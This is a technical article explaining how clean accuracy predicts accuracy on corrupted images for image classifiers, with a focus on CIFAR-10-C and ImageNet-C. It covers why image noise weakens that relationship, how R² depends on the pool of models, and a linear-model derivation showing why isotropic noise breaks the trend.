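# Image noise and the weak link between clean and corrupted accuracy

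## Corruption benchmarks, scatter plots and how a trend is measured

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Its developers train it on labelled pictures and test it on new pictures from the same source. The share it labels correctly is its clean accuracy. In use, the classifier also has to classify pictures that differ from its training pictures because the camera, the place or the weather has changed. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift, and they measure its effect on accuracy by running the classifier on a second test set with the shift.

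On many shifted test sets, a classifier's clean accuracy predicts its shifted accuracy almost exactly. The clearest exceptions come from image noise, the random speckle a camera produces in poor light. When researchers add noise to ordinary test pictures, two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can end up tens of percentage points apart. Most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used networks that are old by 2026 standards, so their scores are of historical interest. Later work has tried to explain the pattern in those scores.

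*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural shifts, which use unmodified photographs collected in a different way, from synthetic shifts, which come from running an algorithm on existing test images. Corruptions are synthetic shifts that imitate everyday damage such as blur, fog or noise. A model's accuracy on the damaged images is its corrupted accuracy.

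### Building the corrupted test sets

The two standard corruption benchmarks are the work of Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They made ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10-C from the test images of CIFAR-10, which has ten categories (airplane, cat, ship and so on) and pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. Fifteen algorithms do the damage, in four families:

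- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each algorithm runs at five severities, numbered 1 to 5, so every test image has 75 corrupted versions, all with the original label. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply one extra corruption per family (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for researchers to tune their methods on. Some later papers include these, for a total of 19 corruptions.

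ImageNet-C is stored as lightly compressed JPEG files, so its images with Gaussian noise also have slight compression damage, and anyone who regenerates the noise will test on slightly different images. The data record *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) holds one array per corruption for CIFAR-10-C, with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 first and the same 10,000 at severity 5 last.

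Hendrycks and Dietterich meant both sets for testing only. They discourage training on the fifteen corruptions and want researchers who do so to state it. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. Because uniform noise looks a lot like Gaussian noise, one of the fifteen, a pool of "ordinary" models may include some that were trained on something close to the test.

### The noise formulas

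A colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. Let x be one of these numbers, scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The function clip( ) changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. A constant c sets the strength of the corruption.

Gaussian noise adds a draw from the normal distribution:

x′ = clip(x + c·ε), with ε drawn from N(0, 1).

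Each number in the image gets an independent noise draw with the same variance, so the noise is isotropic, meaning it has no preferred direction and no correlation between neighbouring pixels. It imitates the noise in images taken in low light.

Shot noise imitates the fact that light arrives in discrete photons:

x′ = clip(Poisson(c·x) / c).

Here c is the number of photons that a fully bright value would collect on average. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so before clipping x′ has mean x and variance x/c. Black values stay black, bright values get the most noise, and lowering c increases the noise.

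Impulse noise replaces a fraction c of an image's pixel values with 0 or 1, chosen with equal probability. It does this separately in each of the three colour channels, which produces scattered coloured specks. Hendrycks and Dietterich give bit errors as a possible cause in practice.

Their paper does not list the constants, but their code contains them. YAMLE, an open-source Python library, includes a version of their corruption code adapted to images of any size. It uses one set of constants for images up to 32 pixels wide (CIFAR-10) and another for images at least 65 pixels wide (ImageNet).

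| Noise and benchmark | Sev. 1 | Sev. 2 | Sev. 3 | Sev. 4 | Sev. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, CIFAR-10-C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian, ImageNet-C | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot, CIFAR-10-C | 500 | 250 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Shot, ImageNet-C | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse, CIFAR-10-C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Impulse, ImageNet-C | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

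Noise at a given severity is much stronger in ImageNet-C than in CIFAR-10-C. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C falls between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C, and its strongest shot noise is only a little stronger than the weakest in ImageNet-C. In ImageNet-C's shot noise at severity 5, a fully bright value collects three photons on average, and after clipping every value in the image is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

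Networks usually see ImageNet pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, seven times the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, and can average over neighbouring pixels, so ImageNet-C is not simply the harsher test. Shrinking such a picture to 32 by 32 pixels by averaging 7 by 7 blocks reduces the standard deviation of independent noise from 0.38 to about 0.05 (ignoring clipping), which is less than severity 2 of CIFAR-10-C. Shrinking also destroys fine detail, so this calculation is a rough guide rather than a conversion rate. Still, "Gaussian noise, severity 3" is a different experiment in each benchmark, and a difference between their results may come from the noise level, the image size or the models.

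### One point per model

Researchers usually compare clean and shifted accuracy with a scatter plot. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on one training set and tested each on the ordinary test set and a shifted one. They plotted each model as a point, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical. The models included nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and linear models on raw pixels, as well as dozens of neural network designs. In total, the study covered more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 test-set evaluations.

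Miller and colleagues plot accuracy on a probit scale instead of as raw percentages. Accuracy is bounded, and a gain of five points means something different at 50% than at 90%, where it halves the errors. The probit scale corrects for this by replacing an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 95% becomes 1.64. The step from 50% to 55% has length 0.13 on this scale, and the step from 90% to 95% has length 0.36. The choice has some theoretical support, since two classes of Gaussian data give straight lines on exactly this scale, but the practical reason for it is that the plots come out straighter. Straightness is measured by R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy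 that the fitted linear trend accounts for. For ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 on percentage axes and 1.0, after rounding, on probit axes.

ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2 are the reference cases for a tight trend. Researchers built each one by repeating the procedure behind an existing benchmark with new images. ImageNet-V2 reproduces the ImageNet test set, and CIFAR-10.2 draws on the same source of tiny web images as CIFAR-10 but uses different annotators. Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.996 across 219 models on ImageNet-V2 and 0.997 across 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.2.

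Even when the trend is tight, nearly all models do worse on the new images. On CIFAR-10.1, an earlier reproduction, a standard network loses 8 to 9 points. The loss follows a very regular pattern across models, which older theory gave little reason to expect. That theory only bounds the gap between the two accuracies by some distance between the two distributions, so models could land anywhere within a wide band. Miller and colleagues saved a network after each of its 350 passes through the training data, cut the training set to as few as 1,000 images, and varied network depth, learning rate and regularization. Each change moved the models along the same line.

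### Effective robustness

If clean accuracy predicts most of the shifted accuracy, a high score under shift is poor evidence that a model is robust. An early example comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark. It scores a model by adding up its error rates over the five severities of each corruption, dividing by the same sum for AlexNet (a network from 2012), and averaging over the fifteen corruptions. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, gets 76.7% against AlexNet's 100%, a clear improvement. A second score first subtracts each model's clean error, so that only the additional errors count. On that score ResNet-50 gets 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet, so most of its apparent improvement came from higher accuracy on clean images.

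Subtraction is a crude correction, though. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that goes from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second has the better shifted accuracy and the first has the smaller drop. To call either of them robust one needs to know what a normal model with the same clean accuracy would score, and the linear trend supplies that number. Their definition of effective robustness is

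ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the clean and shifted accuracies of model f, and β is the baseline, the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts from a given clean accuracy.

Suppose the trend on some shift has slope 0.8 and intercept −0.4 on the probit scale. A clean accuracy of 95% is 1.64 on that scale, so the line predicts 0.92, which converts back to 82% accuracy on the shifted images. If the model actually scores 87%, its effective robustness is 5 points. A model with 98% clean accuracy and the same 87% would be about 2 points below the line, so it would be less robust than its clean accuracy suggests.

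Taori and colleagues fit β only to standard models, meaning those trained on the usual ImageNet data with no special measures for robustness (78 of the 204 in their study). They fit it on a logit scale, ln(p/(1−p)), which behaves almost like the probit. The choice of which models count as standard determines where ρ is zero. The definition also assumes that a baseline exists. If the points don't fall near a line, ρ can still be calculated, but it mostly reflects which other models were in the fit. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that on other shifts the baseline may depend on more than clean accuracy, for instance on the network's design.

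Relative robustness is used alongside ρ and is the difference in shifted accuracy between a model with an intervention and the same model without it. Both measures are needed because an intervention can raise a model above the line by lowering its clean accuracy faster than its shifted accuracy, which is undesirable.

### What weak tracking can mean

People say that clean accuracy "barely tracks" corrupted accuracy in several situations that look quite different on the plot.

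The points may scatter loosely, as they do for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images that models classify by whether they contain tumour. The shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's images. R² was 0.40, and it was still 0.39 after averaging each model over ten training runs, so random variation between training runs does not account for the spread.

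A trend can also be tight and nearly flat. If the slope is 0.2, raising clean accuracy from 90% to 95% lifts a corrupted accuracy of 50% to only about 53%. Higher clean accuracy then barely improves corrupted accuracy but can still predict it precisely, and R² can be high. For example, R² is 0.96 if the standard deviation is 0.02 for the points around the line and 0.5 for the clean accuracies. If the slope is zero, R² is also zero, however close the points are to the line.

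Chance accuracy is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, and a severe enough shift pushes weak models towards that floor whatever their clean accuracy. AlexNet gets 56.5% of clean ImageNet images right. Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures put its accuracy, averaged over the five severities, at 11.4% under Gaussian noise, 10.6% under shot noise and 7.7% under impulse noise, and its accuracy at the higher severities must be well below those averages. Models near the floor get similar scores because none can fall much further. Taori and colleagues show a sharp case in ImageNet-A, whose makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score near chance, while scores rise steeply among models with higher clean accuracy, so the plot bends sharply at ResNet-50. A single straight line through such a plot would be meaningless, so they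 fitted two. The probit scale does not solve this problem, because it stretches small accuracies. The difference between 1% and 2% takes up as much room as the difference between 50% and 61%, so a few very weak models can distort the fit.

### R² depends on which models are in the plot

The most common summary of these plots is R², and it mixes the tightness of the trend with the choice of models. Write b for the slope, s for the standard deviation of the clean accuracies in the model pool and r for the residual spread, all on the probit scale. Then

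R² = b²s² / (b²s² + r²).

Suppose the slope b is 0.8 and the residual spread r is 0.2. Where the line predicts 60% corrupted accuracy, a typical model then lands somewhere between 52% and 67%. If the clean accuracies have a spread s of 0.5, then b²s² is 0.16, r² is 0.04, and R² is 0.80, which most readers would call a good fit. If the line and the scatter stay the same but the pool includes only models whose clean accuracies have a spread of 0.1, b²s² falls to 0.0064 and R² to 0.14. Around a clean accuracy of 93%, most models in the wide pool fall between about 84% and 98%, and most in the narrow pool between about 92% and 94%, which is roughly the range one gets by plotting only good modern networks. R² is lower in the narrow pool even though the corruption is the same and any single model's corrupted accuracy is exactly as hard to predict as before.

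The trends on the reproduced test sets are tight enough that R² would stay high even in the narrow pool. With the same slope and a clean spread of 0.5, an R² of 0.997 requires a residual spread of about 0.02, a tenth of the value above. The narrow pool would then give an R² of 0.93.

Something close to the narrow pool has occurred in real data. iWildCam is a collection of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras, and its first version put some pictures from the same burst into both the training set and the clean test set. Miller and colleagues found that fine-tuned models all did very well on that clean test but varied widely on new cameras, so their points formed a nearly vertical cloud at the right of the plot. When a later version split the images by date, the same kind of models followed a trend with an R² of 0.88. Some training settings also changed, but Miller and colleagues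 are confident that the split was the main cause.

R² values are safest to compare when they come from the same models, and even then the slope of the fit can affect them. Fits within a single study can use different sets of models. In Miller and colleagues' summary of their CIFAR-10 results, the fit uses 1,060 models for CIFAR-10.2, 790 for the fog corruption and 519 for the brightness corruption.

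## Clean against corrupted accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Miller and colleagues plotted clean against corrupted accuracy for all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and the strength of the relationship varies greatly between corruptions. Under fog, the points lie almost as close to a straight line as they do on a newly collected test set. Under Gaussian noise, they are widely scattered, with an R² of 0.44, one of the weakest fits in the benchmark.

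### The models and the severity

The testbed holds 1,895 fully trained CIFAR-10 models, and different plots use different subsets of them. Most are convolutional networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters across a picture. They come from thirteen design families and differ in depth, width and training settings. Others are networks that were first trained to classify ImageNet and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on CIFAR-10. The rest are older, non-neural methods. Including copies saved during training, the study has 39,677 evaluations on CIFAR-10-C test sets.

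Miller and colleagues do not name a severity in their description of these plots. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) reused 467 of the CIFAR-10 networks in *Agreement-on-the-Line* and tested each one on the images of all five severities together. Very weak noise barely changes a picture, so corrupted accuracy stays close to clean accuracy and the trend is almost bound to be tight. A plot that pools all five severities includes these easy cases, so it will usually look tighter than a plot of severity 5 alone.

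### Which corruptions keep the trend

Miller and colleagues highlight eight corruptions with very clean linear trends, each with an R² of about 0.94 or more: fog, brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic distortion, spatter and saturation. These include all four weather corruptions, but only one of the four standard blurs and none of the noise corruptions. The eight are selected as good examples, so other corruptions may also have decent trends, but Miller and colleagues report no linear trend for several of the others.

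The fog results show that changing pixels algorithmically does not by itself break the trend. Miller and colleagues varied model settings, the amount of training data and the length of training, and the results for fog stayed on one line with an R² above 0.99, as they did on CIFAR-10.2. Baek and colleagues likewise found random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines on the same fog line as the neural networks.

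The table below lists the fits that the two groups report numerically. The third column is the ratio of the scatter around the line to the spread that the line accounts for, both on the probit scale. This ratio equals √((1 − R²)/R²).

| Test set | R² | Scatter relative to trend | Fitted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 (new images) | 0.997 | 0.05 | Miller and colleagues |
| Fog, all severities | 0.995 | 0.07 | Baek and colleagues |
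| Fog | 0.990 | 0.10 | Miller and colleagues |
| Snow, all severities | 0.974 | 0.16 | Baek and colleagues |
| Brightness | 0.940 | 0.25 | Miller and colleagues |
| Gaussian noise | 0.44 | 1.13 | Miller and colleagues |

Relative to the trend, the scatter under brightness (R² = 0.94) is two and a half times as large as under fog (R² = 0.99). Under Gaussian noise, the scatter is larger than the spread that the line accounts for.

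Baek and colleagues fitted almost the same line to snow and to CIFAR-10.2. The slope is 0.762 for snow and 0.768 for CIFAR-10.2, and the intercepts are −0.289 and −0.287. On either line, a network with 95% clean accuracy has about 83% or 84% accuracy on the shifted data. But R² is 0.974 for snow and 0.999 for CIFAR-10.2, which means that networks scatter about five times as widely around the snow line. The average drop in accuracy under a shift is therefore a poor guide to how closely individual models follow the trend.

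For shot and impulse noise on CIFAR-10-C, both groups report R² only on their plots. Miller and colleagues discuss Gaussian noise in the most detail because it is easy to describe mathematically. They found that R² rises to 0.93 when the added noise has the same covariance as the images, so the weak fit depends on the kind of noise.

### Equal clean accuracy, forty points apart

Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) give the clearest description of the Gaussian noise plot in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, which tested more than 30 network designs. They report that models with around 92 to 95% clean accuracy score anywhere between 10% and 50% on the shifted images. They give this single range for both CIFAR-10-C Gaussian noise and the tumour images of Camelyon17, without naming a severity. The range fits the Gaussian noise results much better, because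 Camelyon17 has only two categories and guessing already gets 50%.

On noisy pictures, the worst of these networks do no better than guessing, while the best get half right. With 10,000 test pictures, that is a difference of 4,000 correct answers, although the same networks differ by at most 300 on clean pictures.

Clean accuracy can explain only a small part of this spread. On the probit scale, the range from 92% to 95% is 0.24 wide, and the range from 10% to 50% is 1.28 wide. If noise had the slope of 0.83 that Baek and colleagues found for fog, the clean range would correspond to corrupted accuracies from about 27% to 34% in the middle of the cloud of points. The remaining differences must come from something else about the networks, because the choice of test pictures adds far too little variation to explain them. The standard error of an accuracy of 30% on 10,000 pictures is less than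 half a percentage point.

Whether clean accuracy predicts corrupted accuracy matters to anyone who wants to choose a model or forecast its accuracy without labelled examples of the new conditions. Baek and colleagues developed a forecasting method based on agreement, the share of images to which two networks give the same label, which can be measured without correct labels. They found that where clean and shifted accuracy follow a line, clean and shifted agreement between pairs of networks follow a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. One can therefore fit the line to agreement on unlabelled images and use it to predict a network's shifted accuracy from its clean accuracy.

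Where the accuracy trend is tight, these predictions are off by 2 points or less on average. On CIFAR-10-C Gaussian noise, Kim and colleagues measured an estimation error of 11.99% for ordinary networks. They reduced it to 2.34% by first updating the networks on the unlabelled noisy images, which also restores the trend.

The method gives some warning before it fails, because Baek and colleagues observed that agreement stops following a line on the same shifts where accuracy does. On Camelyon17, for example, they found an R² of 0.263 for accuracy and 0.226 for agreement. A developer with a set of networks and unlabelled noisy pictures can therefore check whether clean accuracy is a reasonable basis for choosing between the networks. The check does not work with a single network.

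### The trend on ImageNet-C

Miller and colleagues also plotted clean against corrupted accuracy for neural networks trained on ImageNet, and found more linear trends on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. They claim this for each corruption in the main text but only for many corruptions in the appendix. They leave the explanation to future work.

The appendix wording is safer. Kim and colleagues list ImageNet-C shot noise, CIFAR-10-C Gaussian noise, Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs of iWildCam as the four shifts with the weakest trends in their study, all with an R² of at most 0.4. Their study includes the fifteen standard corruptions of both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, so if the list is a strict ranking, shot noise has a weaker trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, the reverse of what Miller and colleagues found. However, the four shifts come from four different datasets, so Kim and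 colleagues may have picked the worst case from each. Even then, an R² of at most 0.4 is hard to reconcile with the idea that noise on ImageNet is a mild case.

Several differences between the two benchmarks could produce the discrepancy.

The range of clean accuracies probably matters most, since a wider range raises R² even if the scatter around the line stays the same. Miller and colleagues started with the ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues had assembled and added others, including many low-accuracy ResNets that they had trained for different lengths of time and on different subsets of the data. These ResNets extend the line to much lower clean accuracies, and their shared design should keep them close together.

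Networks with clean accuracies from 92% to 95% span 0.24 on the probit scale, while ImageNet networks from AlexNet's 56.5% up to 80% span 0.68, nearly three times as much. If the narrower pool has an R² of 0.44, stretching it to the wider range with the same slope and scatter would raise R² to about 0.86. The true effect is likely smaller, because the CIFAR-10 testbed also has networks below 92%. But range alone could account for a large part of the difference, and it would also explain why Kim and colleagues, who tested a few dozen standard designs, found such a weak trend for shot noise on ImageNet-C.

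The training recipes in the pool also matter, since some choices change shifted accuracy without changing clean accuracy. Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed this for the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. They trained over 20,000 models and compared optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight (Adam and RMSProp) with simpler ones that do not. The two groups had similar clean accuracy. Among models matched on clean accuracy, those trained with the simpler optimizers did better under shift in 11 of 12 tasks.

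Those tasks involve changes such as new backgrounds, drawings in place of photographs, and comments about different groups of people, so the result gives little direct evidence about noise. It does mean that models trained with many different recipes can have more scatter than models trained with similar ones. The CIFAR-10 testbed deliberately varies learning rate, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), while many published ImageNet networks come from a few widely copied recipes. The trend on fog held despite the variety in the CIFAR-10 testbed, so variety can be only part of an explanation, and only for corruptions where the recipe matters.

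ImageNet-C has more noise per pixel than CIFAR-10-C, but its images are also larger. Shrinking them to CIFAR-10's size by averaging pixels would leave weaker Gaussian noise than CIFAR-10-C has at every severity, by a factor of about 3.5 at severity 1 and a little under 2 at severity 5. Weaker noise should give a tighter trend, which is consistent with what Miller and colleagues saw.

This argument has two problems. Real networks do not simply shrink their pictures, and AlexNet's collapse under Gaussian noise shows that the noise in ImageNet-C can greatly reduce accuracy. The averaging argument also applies only to noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Miller and colleagues found straighter trends on ImageNet-C for many corruptions, and blur and fog do not average out in this way.

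On the probit scale, chance accuracy is −1.28 for CIFAR-10 and −3.09 for ImageNet. Weak ImageNet networks can therefore keep falling along a line at scores where weak CIFAR-10 networks would cluster near chance, which could help make ImageNet trends longer and straighter. The chance floor cannot explain the 40-point spread on CIFAR-10, though, because a floor pushes points together. Without it, the worst networks would presumably score even lower and the spread would be wider.

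A last candidate comes from an experiment by Miller and colleagues to understand Camelyon17, whose test images come from few tissue slides and resemble one another. They reduced CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 to airplanes and cats, took a few original images per category, and filled the test sets up to 10,000 images with randomly altered copies. The linear fit was very poor with one or two originals per category and much better with hundreds (R² of 0.94 against 0.66 in the case they quote). Doing the same to the training set had much less effect.

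When test images are near-copies, a network tends to get them right or wrong together, so its accuracy varies more. Noise could have a similar effect if it pushes most pictures towards the same wrong category, whatever they show. A test with ten categories would then be more susceptible than one with a thousand. This is a guess, since no experiment here tests it for noise, but it can be checked by looking at which labels the networks give to noisy pictures.

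Of these explanations, the range and make-up of the model pool has the most direct support and is the easiest to test. One could fit a line to each benchmark, using networks that cover the same width of clean accuracy on the probit scale, and compare the residual spread around the lines instead of R². If the spread were as large on ImageNet-C as on CIFAR-10-C, the discrepancy would come from using R² as the summary statistic.

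### Looking for a better predictor than clean accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on clean test data but behave differently elsewhere, and they observed this on ImageNet-C, among other places. Miller and colleagues' plots show that it depends on the corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, models with equal clean accuracy can differ widely in accuracy under Gaussian noise but have nearly the same accuracy under fog. Underspecification therefore depends on the set of models and the shift, and a result for one corruption does not carry over to the next.

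If models with the same clean accuracy perform differently under noise, they must differ in some way that clean accuracy doesn't measure. Another measurement on clean images might detect that difference, and two papers from 2026 look for one.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, look at the features of a network, the list of numbers that its last hidden layer computes for each picture before the final classification step. All pictures of one category form a cloud of points in the space of these numbers. Chou and colleagues describe the clouds by how easily a flat boundary can separate them. Their measure is the smallest number of dimensions, N, to which one can randomly project the clouds and still separate them at least half of the time. A small N means that the categories are well separated. The measure breaks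 down into parts:

N = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + R⁻²)),

where P is the number of clouds, D their effective dimension (roughly, how many directions they extend in), R their effective radius, which describes how far they spread, and Ψ a quantity between 0 and 1 called utility. (R has nothing to do with R² here.) All three quantities give more weight to the points that matter most for drawing the boundary. Lower dimension, smaller radius and higher utility all make the categories easier to separate.

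Chou and colleagues trained networks of five designs on CIFAR-10 with different depths, optimizers, learning rates and weight decay, and many reached almost the same clean accuracy. They then trained new linear classifiers on the networks' features to test how useful those features were for datasets with new categories, such as CIFAR-100. Networks with lower effective dimension and lower utility did worse, and these two measures predicted performance on the new datasets far better than clean accuracy did. The result for dimension is surprising at first, because compact clouds are easier to separate. Chou and colleagues interpret it as overspecialization, in which a network that squeezes each category into a few directions loses information that a new task may need.

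They also compared two sets of published weights for each of 20 ImageNet designs. The newer set always had higher clean accuracy. Where the older set had higher dimension and utility, it did better on new datasets despite its lower clean accuracy. This test is harder than the first because the two sets of weights differ in many aspects of their training.

Noise is a very different shift from new categories, however. A network benefits on new categories from features that it did not need for the old ones. Noise degrades the pictures without changing the categories, and a network that responds to many directions in its input may also respond to more of the noise, so high dimension could be a disadvantage. The work makes it more plausible that clean images contain information about robustness that clean accuracy does not capture, but a separate experiment is needed to test whether dimension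 and utility predict accuracy under Gaussian or shot noise.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, do report results on ImageNet-C. Their score uses only a network's outputs, the probabilities that it assigns to the categories. They take 2,000 pairs of clean ImageNet pictures from the same category and 2,000 pairs from different categories, and compute the squared distance between the two outputs in each pair. The score is

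STAMP = 1 − (mean distance within categories) / (mean distance between categories).

A score near 1 means the network gives nearly the same output for all pictures of a category and very different outputs for different categories. A score of 0 means the category makes no difference to the output. Before computing the score, Mahbub and Biswas rescale each network's confidence on 2,000 other clean images, since some networks are systematically more confident than others.

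This score is closely related to clean accuracy. Suppose a network always puts all its probability on one category, is right with probability p, and spreads its errors over many categories. Two pictures from the same category will then rarely get the same output unless the network is right about both, which happens with probability p². The score is therefore about p², so it would rank such networks in the same order as clean accuracy. Anything it adds beyond clean accuracy for real networks must come from how they spread their probability and from errors they repeat within a category.

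Mahbub and Biswas therefore report both a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical, and a partial correlation, which removes what both rankings share with clean accuracy. Across 27 ImageNet networks, the Spearman correlation between the ranking by STAMP and the ranking by accuracy on ImageNet-C is 0.905. The partial correlation is 0.662, the lowest among the five shifted test sets they tried. The highest is 0.949, for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

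A partial correlation of 0.662 means that STAMP accounts for about 44% of the variation in rank that clean accuracy leaves unexplained. That would be a useful improvement, but the estimate is very uncertain with only 27 networks, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. Much of the 0.905 correlation may also reflect clean accuracy. It would result, for example, if STAMP and corrupted accuracy each had a correlation of about 0.85 with clean accuracy and shared some additional information.

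The ImageNet-C figure is an average over fifteen corruptions and five severities, and only three of the corruptions are noise. The correlation between STAMP and accuracy ranges from 0.756 for contrast to 0.929 for brightness, with a mean of 0.876 across corruptions. The three noise types fall within this range, so STAMP ranks the networks reasonably well under noise too. But these correlations don't control for clean accuracy. The networks range from small ResNets to large vision transformers (networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches), and with such differences in quality, clean accuracy might predict corrupted accuracy as well as STAMP does. A convincing test for noise would use networks with nearly equal clean accuracy, like those in the 92 to 95% band on CIFAR-10, and check whether STAMP separates those that score 10% under noise from those that score 50%.

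Mahbub and Biswas expect the partial correlation to increase with the size of the shift, because clean accuracy should explain less and less. Elsewhere they describe it as decreasing with severity, citing much the same five results both times. Their ImageNet-C result therefore rests on measurements of 27 networks rather than on theory, and they do not consistently explain why their score adds the least on synthetic corruptions.

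## Noise with the covariance of natural images

Miller and colleagues proposed that networks with equal clean accuracy differ in accuracy under Gaussian noise because some rely more than others on directions in which clean images hardly vary. A direction is a weighted combination of pixel values, such as the difference between two neighbouring pixels. They derived the idea from a simplified problem with two categories and linear classifiers, where one can calculate every accuracy exactly, and then tested its main consequence on CIFAR-10.

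### A setting where the trend is exact

In the simplified problem, an image is a list x of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Images with label y follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction, so the two categories form round clouds of points on opposite sides of the origin. A linear classifier has a vector θ with one weight per number, and its output is the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx.

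This sum has a normal distribution with mean yθᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. The classifier is right whenever the sum has the same sign as y, so its accuracy is

acc(θ) = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)).

On the probit scale, accuracy is simply the distance from the centre of a cloud to the classifier's boundary, measured in standard deviations.

The shift changes the mean to αμ + βΔ and the standard deviation to γσ. The factor α moves the two clouds closer together or further apart, γ makes them wider or narrower, and Δ is a random direction, a vector of length 1, along which the means move by a distance β. Putting the new values into the formula gives

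Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(acc) + (β/(γσ))·(θᵀΔ/‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line through the origin with slope α/γ. The other term is the departure from the line, and it depends on the overlap between the classifier's weights and the random direction Δ. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and their overlap is typically about 1/√d. Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the departure is no larger than

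(β/(γσ))·√(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

The simulation of this setting used d = 100,000, σ = 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. With these values, departures from the line have a standard deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale, so a classifier for which the line predicts 80% usually lands within about one and a half points of that. If d were 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, with the other values unchanged, the standard deviation would be 0.29 and the usual range would be 71% to 87%. Logistic and ridge regression followed the line in the simulation. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests did too, although they are not linear and the theorem does not cover them.

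Kim and colleagues restate the theorem for clouds with any covariance matrix Σ, not just round ones, provided that the shift only multiplies the mean by α and the covariance by γ². The points then lie exactly on a line through the origin with slope α/γ.

A line through the origin means that a classifier that guesses on clean data also guesses on shifted data. The model has only two categories, but this nearly holds for two lines that Baek and colleagues fitted to real images in ten categories, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. For a network with 10% clean accuracy, the lines for snow and CIFAR-10.2 predict shifted accuracies of 10.3% and 10.2%.

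The theorem also requires the classifier's weights to be independent of Δ, which is true if the developer trained it only on data from the original distribution. Miller and colleagues broke this requirement in two ways. First, they moved the means against the weights of one classifier, with Δ of length 0.03 instead of 1. The departure then no longer shrinks with the dimension, and for the targeted classifier it is 0.47 on the probit scale, enough to lower its accuracy from 80% to 64%. Second, they trained some classifiers with 50 or 100 extra examples from a distribution related to the shifted one. These classifiers had higher shifted accuracy and lower clean accuracy, and they fell roughly on a separate line for each amount of extra data.

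### Why isotropic noise breaks the trend

Neither of those violations applies to Gaussian noise, which is random and takes no account of the classifier. The cause lies in the shape of the clouds. Suppose the pictures in each category have covariance Σ, and the corruption adds independent noise of variance σ′² to every value. The covariance becomes Σ + σ′²I, where I is the identity matrix, and the means stay where they are. The probit of clean accuracy is θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ), and the probit of noisy accuracy is

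θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ + σ′²‖θ‖²).

Dividing the clean value by the noisy one and squaring gives

(clean probit / noisy probit)² = 1 + σ′²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ).

Flipping the sign of every weight flips the sign of both probits, so any line that fits every classifier must pass through the origin, and this ratio must be the same for all of them. That requires θᵀΣθ to be the same multiple of ‖θ‖² for every θ, so Σ must be a multiple of the identity.

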